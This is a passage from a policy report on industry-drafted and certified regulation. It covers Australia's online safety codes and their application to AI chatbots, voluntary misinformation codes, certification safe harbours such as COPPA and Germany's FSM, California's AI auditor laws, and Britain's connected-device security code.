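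The many smaller developers who share AI models online have rarely mentioned the EU AI Act explicitly so far, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing such models. When developers did mention compliance, they mostly said who was responsible for it, often the model's users, and not how they had achieved it. A developer can comply without mentioning the Act, so this is only a rough indication of what developers do.

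Even signatories may still be working out what some commitments require. In October 2026, 15 months after the code, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the commitment on assigning responsibility for risk inside a company. It includes a detailed checklist for the measure that the Commission considers most in need of clarification. A company can meet part of that measure by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. An inspector could verify this change.

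## Australia's industry codes for online safety

Industry associations draft the codes under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021. Once the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers a code, it binds every company in that part of the industry, including those that had no say in it. Julie Inman Grant has been Commissioner since before the Act. By contrast, a developer can refuse to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

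Australia also has a voluntary code on online falsehoods, run by an association that helped write the binding codes. This makes it possible to compare industry drafting with and without a legal backstop in the same country.

### How an industry draft becomes binding

The Act divides the online industry into eight sections: social media; messaging, chat and online games; websites, apps and file storage; search engines; app stores; hosting; internet providers; and makers and suppliers of equipment. Each section's code goes through the same steps:

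1. The Commissioner asks industry associations to draft a code by a set date. As eSafety explains, the Act requires her to give industry this first chance.
2. The associations write the draft, consult the public and submit it.
3. The Commissioner checks the draft against section 140 of the Act. Among other things, the code must apply to companies in that section, deal with their online activities and provide "appropriate community safeguards".
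4. If the draft passes, she may register it, which makes it enforceable.
5. If it fails, she can write a binding standard herself.

A company that breaks a standard is immediately liable to a penalty, while one that breaks a code becomes liable if it ignores a direction to comply. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million per breach, according to eSafety. The public can report suspected breaches, but eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* says the office can't resolve individual disputes between users and services.

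This backstop is unusually credible because the Commissioner already has the power to write a standard. British ministers needed a new act of Parliament to carry out their threat against social media companies. Industry can also remove the threat by submitting a good enough draft, so its effort changes the odds of a stricter rule, as in the earlier numerical example.

### The first round

The first round covered the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terrorist content. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* shows that the Commissioner asked for drafts in April 2022 and later moved the deadline from September to November. InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns* reports that none of the eight drafts met the Act's requirements, although the associations had spent 17 months on them.

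In February 2023 the Commissioner wrote to the associations about the problems, warning that she was unlikely to be satisfied that the drafts met the conditions for registration. The warning appears in eSafety's *RES notification letter* (2023) for messaging and gaming, *SMS notification letter* (2023) for social media, and *DIS notification letter* (2023) for websites and storage.

The associations then rewrote their drafts. In June 2023 the Commissioner accepted five of the eight, covering social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers and equipment. The refusals had evidently led to codes that she considered better.

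She refused the other two codes, one for messaging and gaming and one for websites and storage, because they still lacked appropriate safeguards (eSafety, 2023). The main gap was the detection of known child abuse images. The websites draft did not require file storage services to look for them, and the messaging draft did not require email services and some partly encrypted messaging services to do so, even though the industry had agreed to such detection for the riskiest platforms in the accepted social media code.

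The eighth draft, for search engines, went out of date while the associations were writing it. eSafety says the Commissioner put off her decision in June because the draft did not adequately cover plans to build generative AI into search. The associations submitted a new version on 14 August, and she decided to register it on 7 September. Search companies now had to keep abuse material out of ordinary results and also reduce the risk that their AI features would generate synthetic versions of it. Rewriting the code took about ten weeks, which is fast compared with amending a statute, but the change happened only because the code was still unregistered when the technology arrived.

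The Commissioner's two standards took effect in December 2024. They require many of the services they cover to detect and remove known child abuse material where technically feasible. They also apply to AI services that carry a high risk of producing illegal material and to platforms that distribute AI models, so a company can have duties for hosting a model that somebody else built.

### Age limits for AI chatbots

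The second round, which began in July 2024, aimed to keep children away from material that is legal for adults, such as pornography, and from material on self-harm and eating disorders. The Commissioner twice extended the deadline at the industry's request. In June 2025 she registered codes for search engines, hosting and internet providers, but asked for stronger commitments in the others, including on AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner). The associations revised the drafts, and she registered six more codes that September. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* presents the rules on companions as a central part of the new codes.

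Since 9 March 2026, AI services have had to stop Australians under 18 from receiving pornography, extreme violence, and self-harm or eating disorder content. Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites* explains that any service able to generate such material must check users' ages, for instance with a facial age estimate or photo ID. A service can instead comply by filtering the material out for everyone.

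A week before the deadline, Reuters looked at the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Nine had introduced or announced age checks, another 11 had general filters or planned to block Australians, and 30 had taken no apparent steps, according to iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. Some of the 30 told Reuters that they planned to comply but didn't say how. Only 40% of the products were visibly preparing, but they probably had a much higher share of users, because they included most of the large assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Character.AI, a large companion service, had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s.

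The companies that were slow to comply included small foreign ones, from which Australia may be unable to collect fines. The regulator responded by threatening action involving the search engines and app stores through which people find these services. Apple and Google have far more to lose in Australia than a chatbot company with no office there.

CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* describes a review of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI that the Commissioner published the same month. Most of these services relied on users to state their own age. eSafety notes that many did not check their chatbots' output for child abuse material, and that Nomi and Chub AI reported having no dedicated safety staff or moderators. The review came out just as the codes took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging them but can't show whether they worked.

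The best evidence of enforcement against AI services comes from the first-round standards. In September 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a UK-based company whose "nudify" services made fake nude images from ordinary photographs. Australians were visiting the services about 100,000 times a month, and school students had been among the victims. The company blocked Australian users within about three months. After the regulator raised concerns with the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it also changed its terms to require people who upload models to reduce the risk that the models will be misused to create child abuse material.

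These changes in conduct are real, and their timing links them to the standards. However, the nudify company left Australia without making its product safe, so its users elsewhere saw no benefit. Companies that help draft a code can also withdraw a service rather than apply the code to it. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, helped draft the second-round codes, but in March 2026 it stopped offering pornography on its free services in Australia instead of checking ages.

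No one has yet measured the codes' effect on children. A survey that eSafety cites found that 26% of children aged 10 to 15 had seen sexual images or videos online, and 19% of the age group had done so in the previous 12 months. Repeating the survey could indicate whether exposure had fallen, but the codes' effect would be hard to separate from that of Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025.

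### The voluntary code on misinformation

The Digital Industry Group (DIGI), an association whose members include Google and Meta, helped draft the binding codes. It also runs the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation, which it modelled on the EU's disinformation code and launched in February 2021 at the government's request. Disinformation here means falsehoods people spread on purpose, while misinformation includes those they spread innocently.

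Every signatory to DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021) makes some minimum commitments, including safeguards against the harm that falsehoods may cause. Signatories can opt in to other commitments, and they publish annual reports on their work. Mumbrella's *Digital platforms sign up for new code to manage online misinformation* lists the first six as Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitter. Adobe, Apple and Twitch have since joined, and Twitter, renamed X, is no longer a signatory, so there are now eight.

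Under DIGI's complaints process, a committee with independent members considers whether a signatory has broken its commitments, but does not rule on individual posts. In 2023 the campaign group Reset.Tech Australia complained that X had removed the option to report political misinformation shortly before a national referendum on Indigenous representation. The committee found a serious breach, and after X did nothing to remedy it, the committee withdrew X's status as a signatory in November.

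The process worked as designed, and industry bodies rarely expel large companies. Responsible Care had expelled no members for breaking its codes by the late 1990s. X, then called Twitter, had even been a founding member of DIGI. But expulsion freed X from the commitments it had broken, and X does not seem to have lost anything else.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, oversees the code but cannot enforce it. ACMA promotes transparency and reports to the government on whether the code is adequate, most recently in its *Fourth report on digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements* (2025). In 2023 it complained that signatories' reports lacked consistent Australian data on whether their measures worked. Reviewers had made much the same complaint about the first EU code.

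A bill in 2024 would have given ACMA powers like the eSafety Commissioner's to demand information from platforms, register industry codes and write standards if the codes failed. Opponents feared that platforms would remove lawful opinions to avoid fines, and the government abandoned the bill that November because it could not win a majority in the Senate. DIGI's code remained the only instrument that dealt with misinformation, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

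The main question in DIGI's 2025 review of its disinformation and misinformation code was whether to drop misinformation and cover only disinformation, as UTS (2025) reported. One response, the *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, argued strongly against the narrower scope. Consultation closed in November 2025, and DIGI does not appear to have announced the outcome. ACMA's *Online disinformation and misinformation* still listed eight signatories in mid-2026.

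The timing fits the idea that companies promise less once a law seems less likely, but does not prove it. Platforms were also retreating from work on misinformation in other countries, and the 2022 review had strengthened the code before any bill existed.

### What besides the backstop could explain the difference

The drafter can't explain much, because DIGI worked on both sets of codes. Four other differences might.

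The most important factor is the material itself. Known child abuse images are illegal and easy for software to recognise, while most misinformation is lawful and people disagree about what is false. Even with full powers, ACMA would have had trouble writing a standard on misinformation as precise as one on known abuse images. The second-round codes partly test this explanation because they bind companies over material that adults may lawfully see, though checking a user's age is still much easier than checking whether a claim is true.

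The two schemes also differed in political support. Both major parties backed the Online Safety Act, while the misinformation bill led to a dispute about free speech. Broad support makes a scheme easier to run, because the regulator can refuse an industry's draft more confidently. It also helps to explain why the online safety scheme has a backstop and the misinformation scheme doesn't.

A binding code applies to every company in its section of the industry, so its success depends on implementation rather than uptake. DIGI's code is voluntary, and the companies that sign it are likely to be those that find its promises easiest to keep.

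Finally, X changed owners in 2022 and cut back its moderation, which made a breach more likely however the code was designed. But its treatment in late 2023 does show that legal power can impose an obligation a company can't escape by giving up a membership. A month before DIGI expelled X, the eSafety Commissioner fined it A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about how it dealt with child abuse material. She used a different part of the Act from the codes. X challenged the fine in court and lost.

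### The objections to industry drafting

Critics of the binding codes argue that an industry will write the weakest text that the regulator might accept, and the incentives support their argument. Suppose a code strict enough to pass would cost the industry 10 units, a weaker one 6 and a standard 15. If every refusal led directly to a standard, a weak draft would be worth submitting only if its chance of acceptance was above 56%. In practice the Commissioner first explains what is wrong and lets the associations try again, so a weak first draft carries little risk and gives them more time. All eight first drafts failed, as one would expect, although the associations were also working with a new and rather vague legal test.

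eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) describes the codes as "drafted by industry, for industry". It adds that the Commissioner registered them because they provided appropriate safeguards, and that she will act against systemic non-compliance. Her power to refuse a code does set a minimum standard, but she has no obvious way to reject an adequate code because a better one was possible.

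The process is also slow. The table counts the months from the Commissioner's first request to the date each rule took effect.

| Rules | First request | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five first-round codes | April 2022 | December 2023 | 20 |
| Search engine code | April 2022 | March 2024 | 23 |
| Two standards | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| Three age-restriction codes | July 2024 | December 2025 | 18 |
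| Six age-restriction codes | July 2024 | March 2026 | 20 |

Binding rules took longest to reach the services with the weakest drafts. An association that wanted delay could therefore have gained a year by submitting a weak draft, which weakens the threat of a standard. The second round was only slightly faster than the first, even though everyone involved had more experience.

The sharpest dispute was over private messaging. Capital Brief's *eSafety releases draft online sexual abuse and terror content codes* reported that the draft standards covered end-to-end encrypted services, where even the provider cannot read messages. Privacy groups and technology companies feared that a duty to detect abuse images would force providers to scan messages before encryption or weaken the encryption itself. The Commissioner said she had never intended this, and in response to the criticism, the final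 standards state that a provider need not build a systemic weakness into an encrypted service. Encrypted services must still take other steps against abuse, and which steps are compatible with privacy is still disputed.

Age checks raise a separate privacy problem because they may require adults to hand over a photograph or an identity document. In a statement carried by Medianet (2025), Inman Grant replied that the codes bar companies from using or disclosing personal information in breach of privacy law. Ordinary messaging services do not have to check ages. Where services do check ages, the ban on misuse does not prevent the data from being stolen.

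### The move to a duty of care

Parliament has now decided to replace the codes. An independent review of the Act concluded that the codes had provided important protections but could no longer deal with the scale and complexity of online harm. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) summarises the review and lists "moving beyond a burdensome and complicated co-regulatory code-making framework" among the benefits of reform. During the first round, Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group that agreed with the government on little else on this subject, had called the Act's approach a source of "much confusion" in its *Submission*.

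The reviewers' deeper objection was to rules about types of content. Such rules can require a platform to remove an illegal video, but they do not easily cover a recommendation system that keeps showing a child harmful posts or a feature that lets strangers contact children.

On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law, which makes companies responsible for preventing foreseeable harm from their services. Platforms must assess their risks at least once a year and tell the regulator before making changes that could create new ones (Goel, 2026, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*). The maximum fine rises from A$49.5 million to A$109 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above about A$2.2 billion. Users will also be able to sue platforms directly. *Digital Duty of Care could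 cost Big Tech billions* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government conceded this right in return for the Greens' votes in the Senate.

The lower house amended the bill to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment addresses children's relationships with chatbots, while the age-restriction codes mostly cover the content that chatbots show them.

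The law takes effect in a year, and the codes remain in force until then. The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would repeal the whole system of industry codes and standards for online content. The government's plan included a new power to make codes that support the duty, but without safe harbours. In Britain, by contrast, a company that follows Ofcom's code counts as complying with the Online Safety Act.

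DIGI says the new law is too vague for businesses to know how to comply (Daily Maverick, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). The complaint is reasonable, although the association has an interest in keeping a system in which it writes the rules. A detailed code specified when a search company had to blur an image, whereas under a general duty the company must predict what a regulator or court will find sufficient. How clear the duty becomes will depend largely on the guidance the Commissioner issues during 2027.

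The dispute over private communications has also carried over to the bill. Google told a Senate inquiry that the bill might force it to check ages for email, messaging and file storage, according to Information Age's *Google says Aussies face more age checks under 'duty of care'*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (Johnson and Ambrose, 2026) that the regulator's enforcement powers threatened encryption. In response to a related warning that platforms would remove too much, Inman Grant said she had seen no sign of it in the past two years. Biometric Update's *Australia gets conflicting feedback on Digital Duty of Care* quotes her as saying companies try to show as much material as they can, however harmful. Her answer is reasonable for public posts, but it does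 not address what a provider may have to do with private files.

A statute is not necessarily quicker than a code. Politicians argued about the duty for two years before it passed, and with the year's delay it will have taken about three, longer than even the two standards took. The duty may also leave open the gap that the 2024 bill was meant to fill. UTS (2026) concluded from the September draft that the duty was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or elections in practice, so DIGI's voluntary code may remain Australia's main rule on misinformation.

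## Certification in exchange for legal protection

Some governments have offered companies a safe harbour through certification, though Australia's new duty of care will not include one. A private body checks a company against an approved standard, and the law treats the certified company more leniently. The state gets more inspections than it could carry out itself, and the company gets more certainty about its legal position.

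The central problem is that companies usually choose and pay their own certifiers. Suppose a certifier has 100 clients that each pay $20,000 a year. It loses $20,000 if it refuses to certify a client that doesn't meet the standard, and $2 million if the authority withdraws its approval. The certifier therefore makes more money by passing that client, unless doing so raises its chance of losing approval by more than one percentage point. The scheme depends heavily on how closely the authority watches the certifiers.

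### Safe harbours for children's privacy

The oldest digital example comes from the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The Act requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before they collect a child's personal information. An industry group or a company can write its own version of the rules and submit it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which invites public comments and has 180 days to decide. The FTC approves a programme only if its rules protect children at least as well as the government's, it reviews every member at least once a year, and it disciplines members that break the rules.

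A member that follows the programme's approved rules is treated as complying with the government's rules. The FTC can still investigate it, but must consider its record in the programme and whether it has fixed the problem. This protection can be valuable because penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. In 2016 New York's attorney general settled with four companies over tracking technology on their children's websites. Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid a total of $835,000, while Hasbro paid nothing because it belonged to an approved programme.

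The FTC has approved seven programmes since 2001. Their total membership is hard to establish because, for most of that time, they did not have to publish lists of members. *“Won't Somebody Think of the Children?”* (Reyes, Wijesekera et al., 2018) gives a rough idea of uptake. It tested 5,855 free children's Android apps and could identify only 237 as certified, or about 4%. It found no clear sign that certified apps protected privacy better than others, and some results suggested they protected it less well.

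The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, sold privacy seals to all kinds of websites and also ran one of the approved children's programmes. It told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed to give the FTC more information about its children's programme. In 2017 it paid New York $100,000 over that programme, after the attorney general found that TRUSTe's scans had left out most or all of the child-directed pages on some clients' websites.

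In 2021 the FTC removed a programme from its approved list for the first time. The programme belonged to Aristotle International and had been approved in 2012. FTC staff had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members adequately, and Aristotle withdrew after learning that the FTC was considering revoking its approval. One removal in 20 years suggests that a lax certifier faced little risk of losing its approval, although the FTC may have corrected some problems privately.

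Since July 2025, new rules have required each certification programme to publish a list of its members and their certified services, and to update it every six months. Its annual report to the FTC must cover consumer complaints, disciplinary action and its own business model, including whether it sells members other services, such as training. The FTC can now look for conflicts of interest more easily, but companies still choose and pay their certifiers.

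### Edelman's test of the seals

A lax certifier may attract the companies that least deserve its seal. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

Adverse selection occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people or companies its makers least want. Suppose a seal costs $1,000 a year. A shop that customers already trust might gain only $500 in extra sales, while an unknown site that sends spam might gain $3,000. If both would pass the check, only the spammer has a reason to apply. A stricter check that forced the spammer to spend $2,500 cleaning up its business would raise its total cost to $3,500, so it would not apply.

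Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* assesses sites without relying on the certifier's judgment. It compares lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software checked downloads for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into forms to see which sites sent spam. The journalist Brian Livingston reports that in the first version of the study, in 2006, SiteAdvisor rated 2.5% of about 515,000 popular websites as bad, but 5.4% of the 874 sites with a TRUSTe seal.

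About 47 sites with the seal were bad, compared with the 22 expected at the average rate, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, whose operators have more opportunities to misbehave.

A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American network of consumer organisations, did much better. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reports that SiteAdvisor rated only three of its 284 sites as bad, or 1.1%. The average rate would give seven bad sites, so the low number could be partly luck, but TRUSTe's rate would give 15. The Bureau also charged applicants, between $225 and $5,000 a year, but it examined them in detail and required them to join a local branch. A certifier paid by its clients can evidently still check them strictly, though the stricter seal had about a third as many sites as TRUSTe's.

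Edelman (2006) blamed the certifier's incentives, because it earns money from each seal it issues and nothing for rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe replied that the study did not properly explain its method and assumptions, that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and that some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme. But it also said that, as an accreditation programme, it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which comes close to conceding his point.

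TRUSTe was right that sending spam is different from breaking a privacy policy. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His figures cover TRUSTe's seals in general, so they can't show how well its children's programme worked. They also can't distinguish adverse selection from honest sites becoming careless once they have a seal.

### Germany's regulated self-regulation

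German youth protection law gives a private body the first decision but lets a regulator review it. Since 2003, online companies have been able to join a recognised self-regulation body. One of these is the FSM, a German association for online services whose members have included Google and Deutsche Telekom. If the regulator suspects that a member has exposed children to unsuitable material, the case goes through these steps:

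1. The regulator refers the case to the FSM instead of acting against the company itself. It can act directly only over the most serious material, which is illegal even for adults.
2. An FSM panel decides whether the company has broken the law. It can demand a correction, issue a reprimand, impose a fine or expel the member.
3. The regulator may step in only if the panel fails to decide or exceeds its discretion.

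A panel might, for instance, decide that a violent film clip is suitable for viewers aged 16, while the regulator would have said 18. If a reasonable panel could have reached that decision, the regulator has to accept it. No reasonable panel could decide that the clip was suitable for six-year-olds, so the regulator could act against the company in that case.

To be recognised under the German system, a body must use independent, expert examiners and have funding from many companies. It therefore depends less on any one member than a certifier with few customers depends on each client. Its panel also judges specific complaints, and a regulator can review such a judgement more easily than a seal's general finding that a company is trustworthy.

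Germany carried this model into its 2017 law on illegal posts, the network enforcement law (NetzDG). The law gave platforms 24 hours to handle obvious cases and normally seven days for less obvious ones. A platform could instead refer a difficult case to a recognised body and promise to accept its decision. In January 2020 the government recognised the FSM as one such body, whose panels of lawyers had a week to decide each case. A platform that followed the panel's decision could leave a doubtful post online with little risk of a fine.

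Platforms referred very few cases to the FSM's panels, a tiny fraction of the complaints they received under the German law. YouTube alone received more than 300,000 in the second half of 2020. The panels were meant for the hardest legal questions, and platforms settled most complaints under their own rules. The small caseload makes it difficult to judge whether the panels improved moderation overall. Their role ended in 2024, when the Digital Services Act replaced most of the law.

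### California's SB 813, from immunity to evidence

In 2025 California considered a far more generous exchange for AI companies. State senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general license private certifiers of AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional.

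The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), calls this legal protection "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but keeps its vehicles on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have won a claim against the company or the system's developer, because neither intended the death.

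According to the analysis, such a shield would weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 5%. For a liable developer, it would reduce expected damages by $2.5 million. A developer with a certificate would save nothing, so it would install the safeguard only if the certifier required it, and no certifier can foresee every risk.

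Lawmakers removed most of the protection in stages.

| Version | Who would approve the private checkers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is a complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | The court presumes that the developer of a certified product took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No protection listed |
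| September 2026, signed | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the second version, under which the injured person could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence. By January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed any protection from liability. TechNet, a technology trade association, then complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that the bill's author accepted the final wording on evidence in July 2026, in response to comments from interested groups.

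Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the law, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The audit gives a company no immunity and no presumption in its favour, so a court can consider it and still find the company negligent.

Even this clause may add little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards. An audit might also help a plaintiff, for example if it found a fault that the company then ignored. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the phrase's exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause will have little practical use until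 the agency identifies the relevant standards.

The law lets the agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations", but it no longer provides for certifying AI products. No company has to hire a verifier, and a designation is not a state endorsement of any model. The assessed company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. Each verifier reports annually on its methods, funding and governance. The May 2025 version would also have required each verifier to report the combined results of its assessments, which could have shown whether verifiers ever failed a company.

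### Rules for the auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone selling or carrying out an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with California law must first register. Newsom has since ordered the agency to open the registry in 2027 and publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May that year.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules on auditor independence. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that could impair their judgement, or evaluate systems they helped design. Anyone who had significant responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. The state can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

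These rules would prevent a developer from hiring the firm that helped design its controls to audit it, an abuse that Avani Desai warned was possible under the White House accord. They do little about the payment problem, because the law says that reasonable payment for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. An auditor paid the same fee whatever it finds still has a reason to want the client back next year.

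The final text also has weaker limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could join the company as soon as they finish.

The auditor gives the company a report listing the faults found and anything the auditor could not examine. AB 1405 makes the auditors' identities public but does not require their reports to be published, though other laws can.

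Running the registry could be expensive for such a small profession. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 20 auditors covered that through fees, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The final law may cost less to run, and it caps total fees at the reasonable cost of running the registry without requiring them to cover it, so the state could subsidise the rest.

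### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to be audited every year, but it offers them no legal protection in exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. In the audit report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any important deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor also names the people involved and describes any conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can obtain the full report, and the developer publishes a summary.

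An annual audit requirement removes adverse selection among the companies it covers, because even careful developers must take part and careless ones gain no special status by doing so. But each developer still hires its own auditor and can look for a lenient one. The audit also mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a developer could pass while continuing a dangerous practice that its framework allows.

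California has also begun to require some audits. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that SB 1119, signed the day after SB 813, requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots. Earlier drafts of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would have required audits of large developers, but lawmakers dropped that requirement.

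Newsom's order may lead to stricter rules. In it, he asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on stationing verifiers inside frontier AI companies to check safety frameworks and risk assessments. He also raised the possibility of a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

### The case for licensed verifiers, and the objections

Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue mainly that AI changes faster than statutes, but experts can revise a test within weeks. Private bodies may also recruit specialists more easily than a state agency. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, compares its idea to the private board that sets US accounting standards and to LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings.

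The children's privacy programmes show that a government can run such a system for decades without writing every rule itself. But TRUSTe had the FTC's approval throughout the years when it was skipping annual checks, so a licence alone is weak evidence that a verifier works carefully. A regulator has to test some of the verifier's decisions itself.

The German system does this more directly, because the regulator can examine a panel's decision in an individual case. This review works best when the panel and the regulator can look at the same post or film. An AI verifier might need weeks of tests and confidential company documents to reach a conclusion, and a regulator would need nearly as much expertise as the verifier to repeat the work. This weakens the claim that private verifiers can make up for a lack of technical staff in government.

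In its analysis of the original SB 813, the Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers could compete for clients by lowering their standards. Edelman's results support this worry, and immunity would probably have made adverse selection worse. If certification cost $1 million, a developer that expected to pay $10 million in damages would have a financial reason to buy it, but one that expected to pay $500,000 would not. California's final law reduces this danger because it offers developers so little in exchange for certification.

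If an AI scheme had only one or two verifiers, a regulator might hesitate to remove a bad one because all its clients would lose their verification at the same time. When Aristotle left the children's privacy scheme, by contrast, its members had six other programmes to choose from. A shortage of AI verifiers is a realistic concern. Fathom thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify under the original bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups described the AI auditing profession as almost non-existent.

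In both precedents, the protected company avoids only some action by the state. Parents cannot sue under the children's privacy law, and the German rules only limit what a regulator can do. The first version of SB 813 would have stopped injured people from recovering their losses, even if the certifier had done its job badly. Neither precedent supports going that far, and lawmakers were right to drop the provision.

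Having many companies fund evaluators, as they fund the FSM, could remedy the payment problem. Anthropic proposed something similar for AI in June 2026, suggesting government money or a pooled fund so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. If developers supplied the pool, the industry would still be paying its evaluators, and a company that could choose its own evaluator would still favour a lenient one. A public agency could prevent that by assigning evaluators, but none of the laws in California and Illinois, the Digital Services Act or the White House accord provides for this.

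The draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from June 2026, would have large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The findings would go to a federal centre, so someone other than the client would see them. The centre could refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement and suspend a verifier that broke the rules. By comparing reports from several verifiers, it could also notice if one passed every client while the others found serious faults.

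## Voluntary security codes for connected devices and software

Anyone with a web browser can check in minutes whether a maker of baby monitors tells people how to report a security flaw, whereas an auditor may need weeks inside an AI company to check its controls. Researchers have checked device manufacturers this way every year since 2018. Publishing this information was voluntary in Britain until it became compulsory in 2024, so their figures cover both periods.

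### Britain's code for connected devices

In 2016 attackers took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying a short list of factory passwords, then used the devices to flood other organisations' servers with traffic. The devices' owners suffered little, so they had no strong reason to pay more for a safer product, and they would have struggled to find one. Neve and Rogers (2024) point out in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* that shoppers cannot see how secure a device is, which let many manufacturers ignore even basic precautions.

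Britain's culture department and its National Cyber Security Centre responded with a voluntary code, which they published in draft in March 2018 and in final form that October. The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) contains 13 guidelines. It puts three first because they promise the largest security benefits in the short term:

1. Each device has its own password, with no universal factory setting such as "admin".
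2. The company gives security researchers a public contact point and acts on their reports promptly, normally within 90 days.
3. The company keeps the software updated and tells buyers the minimum period for which updates will continue.

The second measure is a vulnerability disclosure policy. Without one, a researcher who finds a way into a camera may not know whom to tell. Under the usual practice, the researcher reports the flaw to the company privately and publishes it only after the company has fixed it.

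Inside Global Tech's *The UK Publishes a Final Version of Its Code of Practice* (2018) notes that "must" in the draft became "shall" or "should" in the final version. In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, but the UK code was voluntary, so neither word was binding. Only two companies, HP and Centrica Hive, publicly committed to the code at its launch.

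In January 2020 the government announced that it would make the three measures compulsory. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the rules took effect on 29 April 2024. They apply to consumer devices sold in Britain wherever the manufacturer is based, and retailers have duties too. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Manufacturers can still choose a very short update period, as long as they state how long it is.

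### What eight years of surveys found

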